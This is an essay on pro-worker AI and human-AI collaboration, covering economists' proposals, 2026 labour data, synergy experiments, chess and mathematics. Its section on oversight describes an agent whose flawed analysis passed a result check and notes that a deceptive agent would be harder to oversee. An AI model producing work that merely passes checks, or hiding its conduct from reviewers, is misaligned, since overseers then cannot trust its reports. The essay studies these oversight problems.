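The first, the Automator, uses cameras and heat sensors on a worker's hard hat to monitor the work and give instructions. Anyone who can use basic tools and follow directions can do the job, so the airline has no reason to keep paying for years of training. Mechanics' pay would fall even if the airline hired more of them.

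The second, the Assistant, works only with a trained mechanic, who uploads photographs, readings and notes. It asks questions, suggests tests and repairs, and completes the paperwork. It also generates realistic practice cases. With it, mechanics can take on rarer and harder faults, and beginners become experts sooner. Senior mechanics then face more competition, so the Assistant is only partly pro-worker.

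The third, Liftoff, teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first in simulation and then on the job. Acemoglu and colleagues call only this one of the three unequivocally pro-worker, because the space industry needs new experts and has hardly any existing ones to undercut. That label depends on an assumption about the industry and has little to do with the software. If the industry later had plenty of technicians, the same program would merely give them more competition.

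The Automator shows that taking part in the work does not protect people's pay. A person is present at every step, but only provides eyes and hands. The Automator might still benefit people who would otherwise have worse jobs. Ride-hailing apps had this effect when they removed the need for drivers to know the streets. Many more people became drivers, while the average driver's earnings fell from 67 per cent of the national average in 2000 to 55 per cent in 2018.

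The five applied examples in the paper are harder to classify than the imaginary ones. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, which sounds more like speeding up an old task than taking on a new one. The US patent office's AI search tool could help examiners make deeper comparisons or just save them time, and Acemoglu and colleagues only tentatively call it pro-worker. They are still developing their example of a teaching assistant.

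The best evidence of a benefit to workers comes from a Chinese delivery platform. In 2024 it added a chatbot that handles phone calls for couriers with impaired hearing, who had been getting worse reviews than others with similar experience. The chatbot closed the gap, and these couriers went on to outperform their hearing colleagues. But phoning customers was not a new task, so by the paper's classification this looks like expertise-levelling.

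Another example is a tool that guides cleaners through their work orders and uses cameras to check the results. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that it differs little technically from the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss some of its delivery drivers. They think the difference is in what the designers intended, and they do not know which version employers will find more profitable.

### When automation falls short

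Acemoglu and colleagues think today's AI suits collaboration better than automation. AI that replaces an expert, such as a robot surgeon, has to be right almost every time. Errors matter less when a tool assists someone who still supplies the expertise, as a laser level does for a builder.

David Autor and Google's James Manyika argue in The Atlantic that the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows why failed automation makes a bad collaborator. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, as designed. The startled crew had to take over with little recent practice at flying by hand, while facing at least 19 warning and caution messages. The plane could still fly normally, but the crew couldn't make sense of the situation and put it into a stall.

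A head-up display, by contrast, projects the plane's speed, direction and pitch into the pilot's line of sight but leaves the flying to the pilot. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot already has hands on the controls. According to Autor and Manyika, airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing.

This is a strong argument against automation that usually works but sometimes needs a person to take over. It doesn't apply to reliable automation, such as a car's automatic transmission, which Autor and Manyika accept. The case for collaboration therefore weakens as AI becomes more reliable. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues thought that AI was not ready to automate most expert work and that AGI was a distant goal. Their first claim already looks doubtful for programming, since AI writes most of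 the code at major AI companies.

The economists also have an argument that does not depend on AGI being distant. Nobody can be sure when it will arrive, and anyone who assumes it will arrive soon has an excuse to neglect almost every other long-term investment, including people's training. They would therefore prepare for several possible futures. Unlike Aguirre, they do not propose to cap what AI can do. Pro-worker AI is a way of using the technology, and it could exist alongside superhuman systems. It addresses the loss of work and bargaining power, but it would not stop a misaligned system from causing harm.

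### Why firms might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues think the market gives firms too little reason to buy useful pro-worker tools, partly because managers and shareholders can gain from replacing workers even when the economy loses.

Suppose a worker earns $60 an hour but could earn only $40 elsewhere, perhaps because the worker has a strong union or knows the firm's best-selling product unusually well. Economists call the extra $20 a rent. If a machine can do the same job for $50 an hour, the firm saves $10 an hour by buying it, but the worker loses $20. Total income falls by $10 an hour because the machine costs $50 and frees up labour worth only $40 in its next best use. The paper cites evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks with high rents.

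Developers also have reasons to favour automation. They build what their customers will buy, and many customers want to cut costs. *Path dependence*, in which early choices make it harder to switch later, adds to this. The leading AI companies have already built skills and sales operations for automation software. Start-ups often depend on those companies as customers or hope to be bought by them, so they build similar products. Pro-worker tools may take years to develop, and workers may resist having to learn them.

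Acemoglu and colleagues also blame ideology, repeating the complaint in "How AI Fails Us" that the pursuit of AGI steers developers away from tools that would help people.

The argument about rents is the most convincing of these, because it explains how a firm can profit by making the economy poorer. Customers' preference for automation may reflect what works best for them, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that pro-worker tools might be less profitable. They also admit that nobody has authoritative figures on how AI investment is split between automation and pro-worker tools. Their view that the market supplies too little pro-worker AI rests on anecdotes and informal judgement.

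### Nine policy directions

They suggest nine ways for governments to change these incentives. Most have some precedent:

| Direction | What governments would do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to steer AI in both sectors | A 2009 US law helped take electronic health records from about 10 per cent of hospitals to nearly all |
| Expertise in government | Create a federal AI team to advise agencies | Britain's AISI has technical experts, but they test safety |
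| Research grants | Fund work on how AI can support workers' decisions and learning | The US government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024 |
| Competitions | Offer prizes instead of buying to a fixed specification | The Pentagon's research agency runs prize contests, and China backs many rival firms, most of which fail |
| Tax | Tax labour and automation more equally | South Korea scaled back a tax break for automation in the late 2010s |
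| Competition law | Examine mergers and predatory pricing more strictly | Ordinary antitrust cases, which have other aims |
| Worker voice | Give workers a say in how AI develops and how employers use it | German works councils have a say over technology that monitors staff |
| "Expertise theft" | Give people more control over work that companies use to train AI | Copyright, which covers finished works but not an employee's know-how |
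| Licensing | Let less qualified workers do more with AI's help | Many US states let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision |

Governments have used most of these methods, but for other purposes. The law on health records shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but not whether officials could identify the technologies that make workers' skills more valuable. That is the main concern of the paper's best-known critic.

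### Gans's objection

The economist Joshua Gans also wants technology to raise workers' share of income. But he doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is, including the people who proposed it.

He begins with the definition, which he thinks contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A technology that gives more workers the same capability makes that expertise less scarce, so it is odd to require a technology to both expand capabilities and raise their market value.

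The paradox leads the paper to the strange conclusion that expertise-levelling tools are ambiguous because they may reduce experts' pay. Gans points out that education does the same thing. Literate people once benefited greatly from being rare, and universal schooling ended that advantage, yet nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers.

Gans's main point is that nobody can reliably classify a technology before people have used it. Acemoglu and colleagues write that their teaching assistant "might" make teachers more effective and that schools "might" want to hire more teachers. Gans thinks they have to hedge because nobody can know. The same tool could let less qualified people teach well, which would be excellent for places short of teachers but would make the tool expertise-levelling.

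Gans would therefore begin the case for pro-worker AI by identifying what the market fails to price. Economists decided that fossil fuels were a problem in the same way, because their price left out the cost of pollution. Gans grants that the paper spends some time on this, but he can't see how its analysis leads to its policies, which he describes as a list of mostly unobjectionable things the authors would like anyway. Looser licensing would not even seem pro-worker to doctors, because it would expose them to competition.

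The paper contains a partial answer to the paradox, which is that a skill can become both more common and more valuable if demand for it grows faster than supply. For example, the job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 about 246,000 Americans had the job, with median earnings of $113,000. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that expertise-levelling has mixed effects, including benefits for newcomers and customers.

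They have no comparable answer on prediction, and their own cleaning assistant supports Gans, since an employer could turn it into a monitoring system without changing much of the technology. His objection applies most strongly to grants and public purchasing, where an official has to choose a tool in advance. It matters much less for taxes, because if the tax system favours software over staff, a government can correct that without guessing which software will help workers.

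### What happened to jobs by 2026

The best evidence on whether automation and collaboration affect workers differently comes from American payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month through June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6 per cent since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where AI could help with or do the most tasks.

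Young workers were the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. This left employment in the exposed group 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and there was little sign of a change in base pay.

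Brynjolfsson and colleagues then compared occupations by how people used Anthropic's Claude models for that kind of work. Employment of young people fell where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them. Where users mostly worked with it, there was no similar decline, and workers over 40 did slightly better. The researchers suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what beginners have, but adds to what people learn through practice. Thinking Machines Lab makes a similar distinction in its argument about local knowledge.

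This is what one would expect from the Turing Trap, but it does not show that AI was the cause. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and once the researchers allowed for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the diagnosis in an earlier version of the study was flawed, and they and other researchers found that the occupations had been diverging before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. They also acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that national surveys show a smaller gap.

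French data show a similar pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. Firms that used AI intensively had not cut their total staff significantly compared with other firms. But as Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* points out, the researchers measured firms' AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened.

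In Canada, hiring of young people fell at least as much in jobs less exposed to AI. A Statistics Canada study in November compared the six months before ChatGPT with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with low exposure, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs more vulnerable to replacement, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. One of its co-authors mentioned tariffs, immigration and over-hiring of programmers during the pandemic as other influences. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, but it dates the change from 2019, too early for ChatGPT to have started it.

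These studies provide more evidence about exposure to AI in general than about the choice between automation and collaboration. The French measure combines tasks that AI can perform with tasks it can assist. Statistics Canada separates jobs that AI might complement from those it might replace, but it does so by occupation, not by what employers actually installed. The American study comes closest to measuring the choice because it uses real conversations with an AI, but it compares different occupations, and those more prone to automation may be struggling for other reasons.

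A fairer test would compare similar firms that used AI in different ways. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* made a similar comparison among French firms from 2017 to 2020. Employment and sales rose after firms adopted AI, and the effect on jobs varied with how they used it. Even occupations that other researchers had classified as replaceable grew. But the AI of those years could do far less than today's, so these results may not hold for language models and agents.

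The decline in junior hiring also raises a problem that none of these comparisons resolves, which is that the same AI tool can complement one worker and replace another. A senior lawyer who checks and corrects an AI's work all day is clearly collaborating with it. But if the two of them can handle the research that a trainee used to do, the firm may not hire a trainee, and may later have nobody to succeed the senior lawyer.

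## Experiments on whether people and AI do better together

An employer deciding whether to keep people alongside an AI will want to know whether they improve its work. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a person working alone gets 75. The person then reviews the AI's answers, correcting 5 of its 10 errors but changing 10 of its right answers to wrong ones. Together they get 90 + 5 − 10 = 85 right. This is augmentation, because the person did better with the AI than without it, but not synergy, which would also require the pair to do better than the AI alone.

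When the AI is the stronger of the two, synergy requires the person to correct more errors than they introduce. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The pair then scores

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

which is more than *a* only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, there are nine right answers to spoil for every error to correct, so *c* must be more than nine times *s*. The person in the example corrects half of the errors and spoils a ninth of the right answers, a ratio of only 4.5. With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99.

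The same person would have helped a weaker AI. If the AI had scored 75, the person would have corrected 12.5 errors and spoiled about 8 right answers, and the pair would have scored about 79. With these habits, the pair achieves synergy whenever the AI alone scores between about 64 and 82. The person should work alone if the AI scores below that range, and the AI should work alone if it scores above it. Real people would probably trust a better AI more and overrule it less often. Even so, a partnership can lose its advantage just because the AI improves.

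### What the combined evidence says

The largest attempt to measure whether people and AI do better together is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. On average, people with AI clearly outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53), but did worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

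Researchers use the measure *g* to compare experiments that score performance in different units, such as marks or minutes. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups), with a slight correction for small samples. On a test where the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.53 is a gain of 5.3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 70 per cent of people working alone.

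The figure for synergy is much less certain than the one for augmentation. It comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank to −0.20.

Pairs did better on both measures when people and AI divided the work. This makes sense, because a person who supplies only the part they are good at doesn't have to judge a complete answer from a better-performing machine. But Vaccaro and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. Researchers may divide the work mainly in tasks that suit it, and pairs can improve this way without beating the better of the two working alone.

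The experiments varied so widely that the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. They also don't show how people's skills change over the years. The team included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models were probably well behind those of late 2026. AI agents did most of the searching, reading and extracting of figures. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different company found no wrong figures in the 30 papers it checked.

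*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), by the same team, had found a similar pattern with older, mostly non-generative AI. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, pairs again beat people alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.23). Pairs beat both partners when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

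In one experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds in photographs, with help from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. On the reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI. On the birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can judge when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

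In the 2024 analysis, pairing people with AI had a negative average effect on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (−0.27). The average effect was positive (0.19) when people produced text, images or other open-ended work, but with only 34 results it could have been chance.

### Why people rarely correct a better AI

A recent experiment shows that a strong AI can leave its human partner little to add. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave questions on science, facts, long documents and detecting deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The AI alone got 68.9 per cent right, while the majority answer of three people was right about half the time.

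People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a system that used the human answer on exactly those questions could have reached about 78 per cent accuracy. The researchers' method, which relied on how confident the AI and the people were, reached only 69.3 per cent. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask a person.

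The team then tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their score from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7. Most of this gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, they did not improve significantly. Dividing each question into smaller ones worked well for some long documents and searches for facts, but failed completely at detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think this was because the smaller questions covered what was said in a conversation, but not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

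These participants were not experts, and an expert would presumably find more of the AI's errors, but that advantage can disappear as models learn more. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had done better than either people or the chatbot alone. The participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This is real synergy, but it lasts only while people know things that the model doesn't.

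In their experiments, Recchia and colleagues told people that a model was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

An AI can also make people worse at something they do well. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a test in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses assessed past intensive care cases. They did 53 to 67 per cent better with an AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96 to 120 per cent worse when its predictions were most misleading, which means that some rated fairly safe patients as more urgent than patients in danger.

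Some of the cases that misled the AI had been easy for the nurses working alone. Seeing the AI's prediction changed how the nurses judged the patient, which can prevent the synergy many people would expect from the nurses' and AI's different strengths. An average score would hide this problem, because frequent small gains can outweigh a few disastrous errors.

### Chess, from partnership to spectator

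Chess players have been running a version of this experiment for more than twenty years. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In an essay for the *New York Review of Books*, he recalls having the idea of letting people and computers play as partners (Kasparov, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, 2010). The first such match took place in Spain in 1998.

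In 2005 the chess company ChessBase hosted an online "freestyle" tournament whose rules allowed any kind of help. Before the final, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, then won the tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a strong colleague and computers, by 2.5 points to 1.5. They used three ordinary computers and had outlasted the chess supercomputer Hydra.

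Kasparov concluded from this that a "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process (quoted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*, 2010).

The winners describe their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked a few candidate moves, either from experience or because the programs agreed on them. Each analysed different lines, and they compared the results between programs. In the final's only decisive game, they rejected a move that almost every program ranked first, because they thought another would force Dobrov to misplace his queen. Nielsen (2025), in *When Humans Add Negative Value*, gives a conflicting account, writing that they always played the move their software recommended, without any human analysis.

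"Weak human" is also a little misleading. Both winners had low tournament ratings, but they had studied openings in depth and knew how each program tended to evaluate particular kinds of position. Stephen had tested the opening of that winning game in hundreds of computer games. Some people suspected that Kasparov had secretly helped them, which he denied. The winners may have exaggerated their own skill, but their account names specific moves and is more believable than a retelling twenty years later.

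One short match could not show that partnership was the best way to play. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later chess program to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams and about as many by computers alone, all from 2005 to 2008. The teams gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later program's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the size of their errors. Humans therefore probably did contribute to the teams' play in those years, but less than the legend suggests.

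Human-computer chess teams did not keep their advantage over computers playing alone. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big* reported in 2013 that a person with a computer had generally been better than a computer alone in 2008, but that this was increasingly untrue. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best team with a human came third. Late that year, AlphaZero learned chess within a day and beat a champion program. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) said that the human now added "absolutely nothing" to the team.

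A more hopeful post appeared on the same economics blog a year later. Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018) argues that people had mainly served to settle disagreements between programs, and might do so again once there were several strong programs with different weaknesses. The disagreements did return, but people were no longer needed to settle them. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero with different strategies, chooses between them by itself, and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

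In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, people can hardly improve their computers' play, though they don't make it much worse. In 2017, Jon Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a move that both people and programs had overlooked. But he later became world champion with only two wins, one of them the result of a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he writes that strong tournaments now regularly finish without a single win.

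Many jobs lack the clear rules that make chess well suited to machines, so human help may remain useful in them for longer. Chess players also learn from computers and then compete without them, a benefit that the score of a human-computer pair doesn't measure. Kasparov credits software and databases with producing much younger grandmasters. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at fifteen in 1958, and his record as the youngest stood until 1991. By 2010, players who had learned from computers had broken it twenty more times.

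### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, AI went from useful assistant to independent researcher much faster. In October 2026, an internal version of Claude found a faster way to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT. This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard for computers. Anthropic reported that the model found the core of the method without human input.

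A month later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old open problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas; they verified, simplified and clarified the work. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than mathematicians had resolved in the 33 years up to 2025.

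None of this is a controlled comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two working together. Many mathematicians still work with AI, and Quanta Magazine reported in November that about half of new papers disclosed a contribution from it. But when a model finds the central idea alone, no person was needed to find it. Similarly, in the experiments on AI safety research, starting from a human researcher's idea did not improve the agents' scores.

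Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). The signatories, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics.

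This objection changes what an experiment would have to measure. An AI can produce a correct proof alone, but if the goal is for people to understand why the result is true, no AI can achieve it without them. On this view, Khanna and his colleagues did something important when they simplified and clarified their result.

Even if the medallists' argument is right, mathematicians may not keep their present role. An AI may also become the best at explaining a proof, and people would then take part as its students. They might still need to work on hard problems themselves, if mathematicians come to understand a problem by struggling with it. Counting solved problems cannot test whether people learn this way.

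### Losing skills, and learning when to trust AI

Most experiments last an hour or so, which is too short to show whether people who work with AI become better or worse at their jobs. The best-known evidence that they get worse comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors before and after their clinics began using AI to help find them. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent after it.

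That is a drop of about a fifth, and missing an adenoma can be fatal. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and critics have published serious objections, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, though both should have fallen if the doctors had lost skill. The study also did not randomly assign clinics to use AI, so it cannot show that AI caused the drop.

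Evidence on whether other technologies weaken people's skills is mixed. Automation has left pilots' manual skills mostly intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation and work out what has failed. The crash of Air France Flight 447 fits this pattern. Calculators, by contrast, improved pupils' mathematical skills across dozens of classroom studies. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might do more damage than a calculator because it can take over the thinking, but they treat this as an open question.

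Losing skill would matter most for someone whose job is to check an AI. If the person in the opening example started catching only 3 of the AI's errors instead of 5, the pair's score would fall from 85 to 83. The AI alone would still score 90, so the case for removing the person would look stronger, even though working with the AI had caused the decline.

People might also learn to work better with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment had one session, about 30 questions and no practice. Only 10 of the papers included a condition in which people learned the right answers as they went along, so participants in the rest had almost no way to discover when the AI was reliable.

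Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, the pairs did somewhat better than the better partner alone (*g* = 0.3), although the data were also consistent with no benefit. With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31). An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never find out the answer was wrong can't learn to distrust such explanations.

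This could mean that the meta-analyses underestimate what practised partners can do. But no experiment in the set gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the difference may have other causes. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could track people's answers question by question, people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had enough information to tell that it was better. That would stop them from overriding its right answers and bring the pair up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, they would also have to recognise its mistakes. Many jobs offer little chance to practise this. A doctor, for example, may not learn for years, if ever, that a diagnosis was wrong.

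### A person in the loop is not necessarily in control

Companies and governments often want a person involved for safety, even if that person doesn't improve the average result. In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study of human oversight of AI agents. They argue that a person in a workflow provides oversight only if that person knows what the system can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, can direct it, and can step in early enough to matter. Developers tend to provide a pause button or a request for approval, which are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

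Their main evidence comes from a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The scientists found the fault only when they examined the method.

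A reviewer who checked only the result would have approved this work, even though the same method could have given a badly wrong answer with other flies. Checking the method takes much longer. In another test that Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages to find out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The record of how they reached the two-word answer was 7,230 words long.

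More reliable agents can make the problem worse, because people pay less attention when failures are rare. Passi and Singh warn that these people may be blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent. They want developers to show the few signs that reveal a serious problem, and employers to give reviewers enough time, training and authority to act on them. One scientist in the laboratory checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the left and right legs, which should move in turn. A check like this can catch some large errors without anyone reading everything, but it would miss others, such as labels that had slipped by a single frame of video.

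The study is based on fieldwork, so it shows how oversight fails but not how often. It also covers only honest mistakes. An agent trying to hide something would be harder to check. The failure to detect deception in the experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that dividing the work into small pieces could make checking such an agent even harder.

### Reasons that survive when the AI does better alone

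If an AI scores 90 and the pair scores 85, accuracy is no longer a reason to keep the person, unless the score leaves out something important, such as how much each error costs. Suppose the person corrects 5 errors that would have cost $10,000 each and introduces 10 that cost $1,000 each. The person lowers the score but saves $40,000 overall. The experiment with nurses shows that the opposite can also happen, so an employer would have to measure which errors people catch instead of assuming that they catch the worst ones.

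Safety also remains a reason to keep a person involved, because a good average on past cases cannot show that an AI will never pursue something its users don't want. This reason applies only if the person can detect the problem or stop the system. Some ways of stopping it, such as cutting off its network connection, require less understanding than judging its work. The off-switch game suggests that the power to stop an AI should not depend on whether the AI defers.

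People's authority over goals does not depend on their being more accurate than AI. A system like MAI-DxO may identify a disease better than any doctor, but it can't be more correct than the patient about whether a few extra months of life are worth a painful treatment. An AI might predict the patient's choice well, but many people would still want to choose for themselves. The same applies to how a society should use its hospitals or money. This reason for keeping people involved holds however capable AI becomes, but it applies only to choosing what to do and may leave people very little of the work.

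People may also want to take part so that they can learn, understand or enjoy what they do, and an employer or a customer may then have to accept worse results. A hospital could have its doctors examine some patients without AI to keep up their skills, but if AI finds more adenomas, the doctors will miss some that it would have found. Simulated cases would avoid that harm if they maintained the same skills. Mathematicians can accept slower progress more easily, because nobody is harmed when they take another year to understand a theorem.

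The economists favour collaboration because it gives workers bargaining power. The AI's superiority weakens this argument more than the others, because employers would have less reason to include workers, even though workers would have more reason to want to be included.
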